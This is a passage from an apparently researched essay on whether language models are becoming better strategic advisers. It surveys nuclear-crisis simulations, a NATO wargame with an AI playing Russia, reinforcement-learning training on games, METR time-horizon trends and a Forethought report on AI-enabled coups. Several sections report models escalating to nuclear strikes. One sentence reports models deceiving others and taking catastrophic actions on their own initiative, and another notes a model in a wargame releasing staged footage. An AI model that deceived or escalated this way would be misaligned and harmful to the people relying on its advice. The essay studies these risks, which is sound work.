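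The researchers changed only the country that the model was advising. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. The models' tendencies also varied by subject. On escalation, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly, but no pair did on whether a state should build nuclear weapons.

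Touchent's main finding is that the language of the prompt can change whether a model launches a strike. When victory was certain without a strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in no Japanese runs. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often in Japanese only when it was already winning. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

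To find out why, Touchent told Claude which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Claude launched 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned moral harms that were not in the prompt. With an English prompt and no instruction about reasoning, Claude had launched 40% of the time, so telling it to do all its analysis in English more than doubled the rate.

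In a scenario where launching was the only way to win, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of English runs and 43% of Japanese ones. The Japanese advice was worse by the prompt's stated goal, though many people would prefer an adviser that launched less often.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) found a similar sensitivity to framing in 3,604 simulated games about Greenland. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. All eight escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its original level. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 1.9% of games, which would be a success for the United States but possibly a defeat for another player.

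Older models also varied widely in how much escalation they recommended. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team as the nuclear benchmark, tested eight models from 2024 on 400 scenarios. DeepSeek V3, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The two benchmarks use different scenarios and options, so their results cannot establish a trend.

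These studies do not isolate the effect of better reasoning. Xu and colleagues (2025) come closer. According to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), they found in 14,400 simulations that models could take catastrophic actions and deceive others on their own initiative, and that stronger reasoning often increased these risks. If this holds more widely, people should not expect better reasoning alone to make models more cautious in a crisis.

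### Experts judge an AI opponent

A wargame at George Mason University in November 2025 came closer to measuring competence, because people with relevant experience judged the model's moves. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how fifteen defense attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced a language model playing Russia. Wolfe calls the model ChatGPT 4.0, which was already old at the time. In the scenario, the crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, under naval escort. Afterward, the attachés and four outside experts on Russia assessed how plausible the model's behavior had been.

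The researchers found that the model pursued a consistent strategy over five turns, combining military, economic, legal and media pressure. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The response showed strategic skill because it created a dilemma for the NATO players, who split between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument.

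The reviewers also found objective mistakes. The model justified a "safety zone" by citing a maritime convention that does not provide for one, as the Latvian attaché pointed out during play. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. It proposed an environmental conference that served no clear Russian aim, and it seldom explained why it had chosen one action over another.

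The experts mainly complained that the model was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or reacted out of proportion, whereas they expected a Russian leadership to be more volatile. The models in Payne's game, by contrast, made nuclear threats in almost every match. The design strongly influenced both results, because the prompt for the NATO exercise penalized escalation and Payne's rules rewarded it.

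The exercise has clear limits as a test of skill. The reviewers knew they were judging an AI, and no human team played Russia for comparison. They also judged realism rather than competence, and a model that accurately imitated a leader's blunders would be a realistic opponent even though it would make a bad adviser.

### A valid test across generations

A better test would rerun older models alongside new ones, using the same scenarios and prompts and a stated reasoning effort. It would need to run each scenario several times, because answers vary so much between runs. The prompt should rank the government's goals, as the president's priorities did in the Taiwan game, so that graders can judge the outcome against them.

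Every model should also face the same opponent, either a fixed program or human teams of similar experience. Human experts should play the advised side too, as a standard for comparison.

Experts would then grade the transcripts without knowing whether each came from a person, an old model or a new one. The transcripts would all need to be in the same format first, since a model's writing style could give it away. The graders should score the outcome and the reasoning separately, because luck sometimes makes a reckless gamble succeed or a sensible plan fail.

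This would take a lot of grading. If experts truly prefer the newer model's transcript in 60% of pairs, testers would need about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of telling that preference apart from a coin toss. Several experts should grade the same pairs, because more matches will not produce a meaningful ranking if the experts cannot agree on which transcript is better.

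## Experiments that change a single model

Successive releases usually differ in size, training data and training method all at once, so even a fair comparison can't show why a newer model plays better than an older one. To find a cause, researchers have to change one thing about a single model. Some have switched a model's reasoning on and off, and others have trained a model on games and measured what improved.

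### Reasoning on and off

Longer reasoning helped GPT-5 in chess and Gemini 3.1 Pro in new card games, but it did not reliably help models bargain in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) tested how longer reasoning affects play in three games that two copies of a model play by talking to each other, in English, German and Italian.

- In Deal or No Deal, the players divide a set of items that each of them values differently. After talking, each secretly submits the items it wants. If the requests conflict, both players score zero.
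- In Clean Up, each player sees only its own grid of objects, and the two have to make their grids identical.
- In Air Balloon Survival, the players agree on which of 15 or 35 items to keep without exceeding a weight limit.

The score, out of 100, is the share of games that the models finish within the rules multiplied by the quality of the results. The table gives averages over all three games and languages.

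| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.4 | 90.5 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 |

GPT-5 gained 25 to 37 points in each language, at almost four times the cost. Hakimov and colleagues also report a 56-point gain for Qwen3 and a 21-point loss for Llama 3.3, but both comparisons used two separately trained versions of the model.

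In Deal or No Deal, GPT-5 almost always kept to the format even without reasoning, so little of its gain from reasoning came from breaking fewer rules. Its main fault was to agree on one split in conversation and then submit a different one. This mistake ruined 23 of about 40 English games without reasoning, and two of about 40 with it. When the two copies reached a deal, its quality was about the same with or without reasoning. Dividing the quality score by the agreement rate gives 93% in both settings when each player played for itself. When the players shared a goal, it gives 95% without reasoning and 98% with it. The figures without reasoning come from only 13 deals, but they suggest that reasoning mainly helped GPT-5 carry out its plan.

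Claude 4 already did well at Deal or No Deal. More than three-quarters of its gain came from the balloon game, where its average score rose from 27 to 83. That game requires a lot of arithmetic and searching through many combinations of items.

Reasoning also changed how much the models revealed. When the players shared a goal, GPT-5 mini told its partner the exact value it placed on each item in 12 of 20 English games without reasoning and 17 with it. When each player pursued only its own gain, it did so in nine games without reasoning and none with it. Withholding the values in those games looks like better judgment, because an opponent can exploit them. But the scores could not reflect any benefit a model gained for itself this way, because all three games are scored on how good the result is for the pair. A higher score therefore does not mean that reasoning helps a model get more for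 itself, which may be why these results look better than Zhang and colleagues' bargaining results.

### How a model learns from a game

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Most of the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or a variation on it, which works as follows:

1. The software describes the position, and the model writes out some reasoning and a move. The opponent replies, and they continue until the game ends.
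2. The software turns the result into a reward, such as the chips won or the share of the surplus.
3. The model plays from the same starting point several more times. Its output is partly random, so the games differ.
4. The training program compares each reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the model so that what it wrote in the better games becomes slightly more likely and what it wrote in the worse games slightly less likely.

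The size of the adjustment depends on the game's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model sells the same item four times. It gets 60%, 40% and 20% of the surplus in three negotiations and reaches no deal in the fourth. The average is 30% and the standard deviation is about 22 percentage points, so the advantages are +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3.

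In the basic method, everything the model wrote in a negotiation gets the same advantage. If the model opened well but then gave in too early, training discourages the good opening along with the mistake.

The reward usually depends on following the rules as well as on the result. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts 10 points for an invalid action and ends the game, while the most a player can earn in any of its games is 4 points. Training this way strongly favors learning the rules before learning to play well.

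### Training a negotiator

Bergemann and colleagues used their price negotiations to train two small open models, Qwen3 with 8 billion and with 14 billion parameters. The models first learned, through supervised training, to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself. They then trained with GRPO by negotiating against GPT-4.1. The researchers tested the models at each stage against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training.

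The table shows the larger model's results as a seller when a deal was possible. In each cell, the first figure is against GPT-4.1 and the second is against o3-mini.

| | Deals reached | Share of surplus in those deals |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 97.3%, 94.5% | 39.4%, 33.2% |
| After supervised training | 49.3%, 41.0% | 51% to 68% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0%, 95.5% | 40.2%, 37.8% |

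Supervised training taught the seller to hold out for better prices, but the seller then lost so many deals that it earned less overall. Against GPT-4.1, it earned 38% of the available surplus before training, at most 34% after supervised training and 40% after reinforcement learning (calculated by multiplying the two columns).

The smaller model gained much more from supervised training when it was the buyer. Its deal rate against GPT-4.1 rose from 53.5% to 69.8% and its share of the surplus from 22.4% to 40.8%, so its overall earnings more than doubled. Against o3-mini they nearly quadrupled, so the improvement extended beyond the opponent it would later train against. On the cheapest fifth of items, where there is little room for error, its share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. Reinforcement learning then brought its average share against both opponents back to about where it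 had started.

When no profitable deal was possible, the smaller model, acting as seller, still agreed to a deal 4% of the time before training. Supervised training cut this to 0.5% or less, but after reinforcement learning it was 4% against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward used in reinforcement learning for the increase. A model could earn up to 1.5 points for well-formed messages and consistent offers, plus up to 1 point for its share of the surplus. Accepting a loss and walking away both earned zero points for surplus, so the model had no reason to prefer walking away. The larger model almost never accepted a loss at any stage.

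These loss-making deals are errors of judgment, since the offers were valid. The main results do not include the share of malformed messages at each stage, so some of the smaller buyer's extra deals may have come from learning to use the negotiation software correctly.

### Training on chess

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B on discussions of chess and on games between other models, and then with GRPO, using Stockfish to judge its moves. Each answer earned 0.1 for the right format, 0.3 for a legal move and 0.6 for one of Stockfish's top three moves. When the researchers rewarded only the top moves, training quickly collapsed, probably because the model earned a reward too rarely to learn from it.

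The experiment tested the model on 1,000 positions, with and without a list of legal moves in the prompt. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| | Legal moves | Top-three moves | Top-three share of legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list, untrained | 9.8% | 2.1% | 21% |
| No list, supervised | 66.3% | 13.3% | 20% |
| No list, supervised and reinforcement | 87.6% | 20.2% | 23% |
| List, untrained | 96.2% | 13.4% | 14% |
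| List, supervised | 96.9% | 23.4% | 24% |
| List, supervised and reinforcement | 92.9% | 40.2% | 43% |

Without the list, the trained model found a top move almost ten times as often as before, and nearly all of that improvement came from making more legal moves. As in Pleiss and colleagues' tests, dividing the improvement this way probably understates the gain in judgment. With the list, the untrained model chose no better than a random player, whose moves were in the top three 14.8% of the time. Training tripled the share of good moves, even though the model made slightly fewer legal ones. The training taught the model some of the rules and some good judgment, but a tester who used only one of these prompts would have credited it with teaching only one or the other.

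In full games, the model was also rated much higher with the list (1776) than without it (1472), though each rating comes from only 16 games. A random player that always moves legally was rated 1524. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model still relies on memorized patterns.

They also report that chess training improved the model's scores on programming, mathematics and logic problems. None of those tasks involves an opponent, so the gains may reflect more careful reasoning in general. These gains don't show whether learning chess would make a model better at another game.

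### Carrying skill over to new games

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, through self-play in tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They then tested it on a larger game related to each one: Connect Four, Leduc hold'em and a bigger version of Hanabi. Their version of GRPO gives each turn credit only for what happens from then on. It also compares players only with others in the same role, because moving first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage. Yuan and colleagues report improvements of 28.7% in Leduc hold'em and 22.9% in the larger Hanabi.

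He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, used the same starting model and the same six games, but also rewarded the model for reading the other player. On each turn, the model writes down what it thinks the other player intends, what the other player expects it to do, and what the other player will do next. The starting model then scores these guesses against what the other player actually wrote and did. The guesses count for less than the game:

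total advantage = advantage from the game + 0.2 × advantage from the guesses

He and colleagues tested both methods under the same conditions. The table averages the scores for moving first and second.

| | Untrained Qwen3-4B | MARSHAL | Strat-Reasoner | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Games used in training* | | | | |
| Tic-tac-toe | 67.9 | 78.7 | 75.4 | 84.6 |
| Kuhn poker | 70.4 | 74.5 | 92.3 | 82.1 |
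| Small Hanabi | 58.5 | 77.1 | 80.2 | 86.0 |
| *New games* | | | | |
| Connect Four | 60.6 | 68.8 | 72.6 | 84.5 |
| Leduc hold'em | 58.8 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| Larger Hanabi | 55.5 | 65.7 | 68.6 | 72.8 |

Strat-Reasoner gained an average of 17 points in the games it had trained on and 12 in new ones, while MARSHAL gained 11 and 9. Much of the skill therefore carried over to related games, though the amount varied. For example, Strat-Reasoner gained 22 points in Kuhn poker but only 10 in Leduc hold'em.

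The opponents were also new, but the poker opponents played equilibrium strategies or close approximations, so the scores do not show whether either model learned to exploit a weak player.

Neither set of scores separates legal play from good play. Both methods deduct 10 points for an invalid action and end the game, so a model that learned only to avoid invalid actions would score higher everywhere. This could also explain why a version of MARSHAL trained only on tic-tac-toe got better at Hanabi, although Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to a general skill at planning over several turns.

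He and colleagues have some indirect evidence of better judgment. When they removed the reward for guessing correctly but kept the same prompt, the model did no better than the baseline at small Hanabi, so learning the format alone was evidently not enough. But too large a reward also hurt performance. Raising its weight from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the model's final return in that game from 2.37 to 1.81.

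### From word games to economic games

The new games in those tests closely resemble the old ones. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) used less similar games in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They trained two models on two word games. In one, a speaker describes an object and a listener has to identify it in as few turns as possible. In the other, an attacker tries to trick a defender into saying a secret word, while the defender tries to work out what the word is. The researchers then tested the models on seven economic games, including an auction and the division of a sum of money.

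Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model to do better against the opponent as it currently plays. Wang and colleagues' method adds a term for how changing the model's play would alter what the opponent learns next, and how that would then affect the model. The table shows the average score across the seven economic games.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.5 | 57.7 |
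| Supervised training | 57.2 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| With the added term | 60.1 | 64.3 |

Wang and colleagues give the untrained Qwen3's average as 51.49, but their seven scores for it average 57.7. Using 51.49 would make its total gain look about twice as large as it was. Supervised training on two simpler guessing games, which require little thought about the other player, lowered Qwen3's average from 57.7 to about 55, but this would look like a gain against 51.49. Qwen3's gain from the other word games therefore did not come simply from extra practice at dialogue games. Llama improved with either kind of training.

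The gains were also uneven. Llama's score rose from 69.6 to 98.4 in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but fell from 28.9 to 13.3 in the auction. Two of the seven games account for more than three-quarters of Qwen3's gain. Each game has a single overall score, so the main results do not show how much of the improvement came from fewer invalid answers.

### Small models and frontier models

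All the models in these training experiments have 4 billion to 14 billion parameters. Before training, they make errors that frontier models rarely make, such as choosing illegal chess moves nine times in ten. A frontier model might therefore gain less from the same training, or it might learn subtler skills that a small model cannot.

GPT-5 mini beat both trained models in all three of He and colleagues' new games, but those games may not have been new to GPT-5 mini. Frontier developers disclose little about whether they train on games or negotiation, although OpenAI has said that GPT-4's training data included chess games. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-5 mini's Connect Four score shows how well it learned that game during training or is evidence that general training can prepare a model for a new game better than practice on similar games does.

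## Whether the trend can be extended to superhuman advisers

If general training prepares models for games they have never practiced, more of it might produce a model that gives better strategic advice than any person. A superhuman adviser is one whose advice leads to better outcomes than that of the best human advisers across varied real situations. A model that out-negotiates business-school students does not meet this standard, nor does one whose advice only sounds better than an expert's.

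The best human advisers can consult AI models, so a model might beat every expert who works without AI and still do no better than an expert who uses it.

### The argument for expecting them

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, considers AI that surpasses top human experts at strategic planning, persuasion, weapons development and cyberattacks. It warns that a small group with exclusive access to such AI could seize power. Its argument for how capable this AI would be is based on the AI's numbers, speed and skill.

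Forethought calculates that if AI needs no more computation than a human brain by 2030, one company could run 1 to 10 billion copies. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. They could think much faster, fitting a month or even a year of thought into a day. They would also have learned from far more data than a person could take in over many lifetimes. Once AI can do AI research, Forethought expects progress to speed up so much that all these abilities might arrive at about the same time.

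Forethought's argument is about what would follow if AI became better than people at most things. It acknowledges that such AI is far beyond the AI of 2025. It does not predict a date, but notes that many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible within five or ten years. The argument does not rely on scores from games.

Speed would help an adviser. A model that can read every document overnight and prepare for every likely reply might beat a better strategist who has no time to do either. Running many copies of a model would help less unless someone can tell which copy has the best answer. In chess, the results of games show which analysis was right, but a government that received a million memos about economic sanctions would still have to choose one. Copies of the same model would also probably share many of the same mistakes.

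Anyone who wants to base the forecast on the tests of strategy, instead of on Forethought's argument, needs four premises:

1. Scores on these tests rise with each model generation.
2. They will continue to rise.
3. The scale extends beyond the best humans.
4. The tests measure the skill that an adviser needs.

If any of these is false, the tests do not support the forecast, although it could still come true for other reasons.

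### Uneven gains between releases

Strategy scores have clearly risen over several generations, but less regularly than scores for general ability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares the index with strategy test results for six pairs of models, with the older model first.

| Models | Epoch index | Strategy test |
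|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 | 129.3, 156.2 | Poker, big blinds per 100 hands: −61 to −65, −17.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 146.2, 155.1 | New card games, chips per game: +0.16, +0.63 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.2 | 150.0, 153.8 | Job offer, share of possible value: 0.960, 0.924 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 | 153.8, 158.6 | Chess rating: 1072, 378 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 156.2, 158.6 | Price negotiation, overall score: 0.531, 0.606 |
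| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.6, 156.3 | Price negotiation, overall score: 0.694, 0.660 |

The newer model was clearly the better strategist when the two models were about nine or more index points apart. When they were five points apart or less, the newer one scored higher in only one case out of four. Chance could explain the drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, and the index cannot reliably separate the two Claude models, but the fall in the chess rating is much too large to be due to chance. It is therefore reasonable to expect a model two or three generations newer to be a better strategist, but not to expect this of every new release.

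Models also do not improve equally in every field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra the highest score on Epoch AI's overall index, 166, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. But GPT-6 Astra trails by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The overall index is an even less direct guide to strategy than to software engineering.

### Whether the rise will continue

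The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks on which the model should have a 50% chance of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

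A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, because 2^(12/3.6) is about 10. At that rate, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, also put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of developers' spending on computing. That may still happen, but METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

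Even specialists have trouble judging the pace of progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. But METR's estimate was weak evidence that progress had sped up, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

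Progress could also speed up if AI does more of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as models did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks AI's contribution probably explains most of the increase, and it found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports these conclusions.

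General ability will therefore probably keep rising for some time. Whether strategic advice improves with it depends on how developers train the models. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in fields without such checks.

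Games have clear results too, so developers could probably keep raising scores on them by training on games. Strategic advice gives a much weaker training signal. A company that follows a model's advice on a merger may wait years to find out whether the merger worked, and it never finds out how the alternative would have gone. In politics, people often still disagree decades later about whether a policy succeeded.

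In METR's tests, models do worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best models are now rated "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

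### How the scale decides the forecast

People who agree on the results so far could still reach opposite forecasts by plotting them differently. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale measures AI capability in equal units, as a thermometer does temperature. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If Lewis is right, even the claim that progress has doubled in speed depends on the choice of index.

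In the solved card games, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions had zero regret, so a later model can gain at most 0.9 percentage points. We can suppose, for illustration, that each generation halves the share of mistaken decisions and that mistakes are independent.

| | Zero-regret decisions | Decisions per mistake | Chance of 100 decisions without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 111 | 40% |
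| One generation later | 99.55% | 222 | 64% |
| Two generations later | 99.78% | 444 | 80% |
| Three generations later | 99.89% | 889 | 89% |

Progress would look nearly stopped on a graph of zero-regret decisions but exponential on a graph of decisions per mistake. The first graph is more informative for the card games, where most of the remaining mistakes have almost no effect on the outcome. The second is more informative for tasks where a single mistake causes total failure. Neither graph includes a human score, so neither can show when a model will pass the best humans.

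Time horizons have no upper limit, but no point on the scale represents the best human, so even a horizon of 270 hours would not by itself make a model superhuman at anything. The length of a task is not the same as its difficulty. A chess engine is superhuman at choosing a move, which takes a person minutes, while a program that completes a month of routine office work might do it no better than an ordinary employee.

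The forecast depends more on the growth rate than on the exact horizon. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 30% reduction would mean that models reach the forecast horizon less than two months later. If horizons instead doubled every seven months, METR's older estimate, the forecast for November 2027 would fall from 270 hours to about 90.

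In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that models have much shorter horizons on work inside AI companies than METR's trend implies. For OpenAI's models, the trend implies an 80% success rate on tasks 33 times as long as those on which they reach that rate in the company's own work. For Google's models, the tasks are 41 times as long.

Naam finds that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than METR's, at least at OpenAI between June and October, so the gap is widening. If they were growing equally fast, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of only about a year and a half. His comparison has weaknesses, since he estimates the METR figures from a general index instead of measuring them, and critics have suggested that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Even so, success at 80% is more relevant to advice than success at 50%, because a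 government in a crisis usually can't try again.

### Beyond the best humans

Human ability is not a natural limit, as chess engines showed when they passed the best players long ago. In poker, Libratus beat top professionals at the two-player game in 2017, and Pluribus beat them at the six-player game in 2019. Shadarevian and colleagues class both poker programs as systems specialized for a single game. The programs had exact rules and could play against themselves as often as their designers liked.

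The same approach might work for any contest that a computer can simulate accurately, but nobody has an accurate simulation of an election or a war. A model that practices in an inaccurate simulation may learn to exploit its flaws, just as the models in Payne's nuclear game did well by escalating because his rules rewarded it.

Persuasion is a better example because it has no fixed rules and depends on how another person responds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than these experts, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations.

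This shows that language models can beat experts at a skill that many advisers need. But researchers can see soon after a conversation whether someone changed their mind or gave money, while strategy often lacks such quick, clear feedback. Persuasion also may not depend much on general ability. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that training could make very small models as persuasive as the largest ones. Few people would expect such small models to plan a campaign as well as the largest ones. Persuasiveness can also be dangerous in an adviser, because it makes bad advice harder to reject.

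Forecasting is more central to an adviser's job. A model may improve quickly while catching up with what people already know how to do, and more slowly after that. Some events are also nearly unpredictable, which limits how much any forecaster can outperform others.

Predicting events also differs from predicting the effects of choices. A forecaster might give a ceasefire a 40% chance of lasting until June, but an adviser has to say how a concession by the client would change that chance. The client will then see the result of only the choice they make.

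The strategy tests contain few comparisons with experts. Ratings from games between models don't compare the models with people, no opponent can do much better than break even against a poker program that plays close to equilibrium, and PieArena's human negotiators were students. In software, METR has tested skilled people on the same tasks as the models, and the models usually match or beat them. Nobody has comparable results for professional negotiators or diplomats.

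### From test scores to advice

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which includes some of what advisers do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as planning research projects and graded them by the standards they apply to people. The models had to gather context and use tools, which most benchmarks do not require. In October the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

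In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index.

The faults Epoch AI found would matter a great deal in an adviser. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A strategist who cannot recognize a better plan will reject good advice and gain little from producing many alternatives.

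These tasks had no opponent, so they measure strategic competence only indirectly. They also set the standard at a competent employee, well below the best human adviser. But a model can be worse than an employee at one part of a job and still be superhuman at another. The results are likely to go out of date quickly. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in less than a month.

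OpenAI's own research shows similar unevenness. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) takes its figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. Results varied this much within a single field, so success at one part of strategy is weak evidence of success at the rest.

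Strategy games test some of the skills an adviser needs. The card-game rankings predicted results in new games, including a contract negotiation. But the designers of these games, like those of the business-school cases, fix the goal and the options in advance. A real client may not know which of several goals matters most, and the best advice may be to avoid the contest.

### A better test

The simulated crises have no right answers, so grading them more carefully can help only to a limited extent. A better test would use real decisions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. This would also rule out contamination, because no training data could contain the results.

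METR has piloted part of such a design. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older model achieved in eight. Because the assignment was random, differences in the participants' skill should not favor either model. The result measures how much the models help people rather than how well they perform alone.

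The same method could work for commercial negotiations. Testers would recruit companies that are about to negotiate and record each one's goals and its BATNA. They would then randomly assign each company to one of four sources of advice:

- A team of expert human advisers.
- An older model.
- The newest model.
- Expert advisers who use the newest model.

The advisers would all get the same documents and the same amount of time. The testers would run both models in the same week, with the same prompt, scaffold and reasoning effort. After the talks, they would score the outcome against the goals the company had recorded.

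This would be expensive. Suppose the share of the surplus that companies win has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and the testers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. The number of negotiations each group needs is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25/5)²

or 392. Four groups would need almost 1,600 negotiations. Testers could cut this number by using simulated negotiations with fixed, unpublished scenarios and paid professionals, but they would then learn less about real advice.

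International crises are too rare and too different from one another for a randomized trial. Testers could still ask expert teams, old models and new models for advice on the same unfolding crisis, and require each to state the probability of specific results under every option. They could then score the predictions for the option the government chose. A common method is the Brier score, (p − r)², where p is the stated probability and r is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a ceasefire collapses, an adviser who gave it a 70% chance of lasting scores 0.49, and one who gave it 40% scores 0.16. This would test whether advisers understand the situation, but predictions about the options the government rejected could not be scored.

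Forecasters would publish their predictions, including the scale and the date, before each new model's results came in. Suppose the last three generations had won 50%, 54% and 58% of the surplus for their clients, and human experts had won 65%. Someone who trusted the trend would predict 62% for the next generation and 66%, just past the experts, for the one after. Someone who expected progress to level off might predict 60% and 61%. With 392 negotiations per group, each average would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is too large to tell the two forecasts apart at the next generation but probably small enough at the one after.
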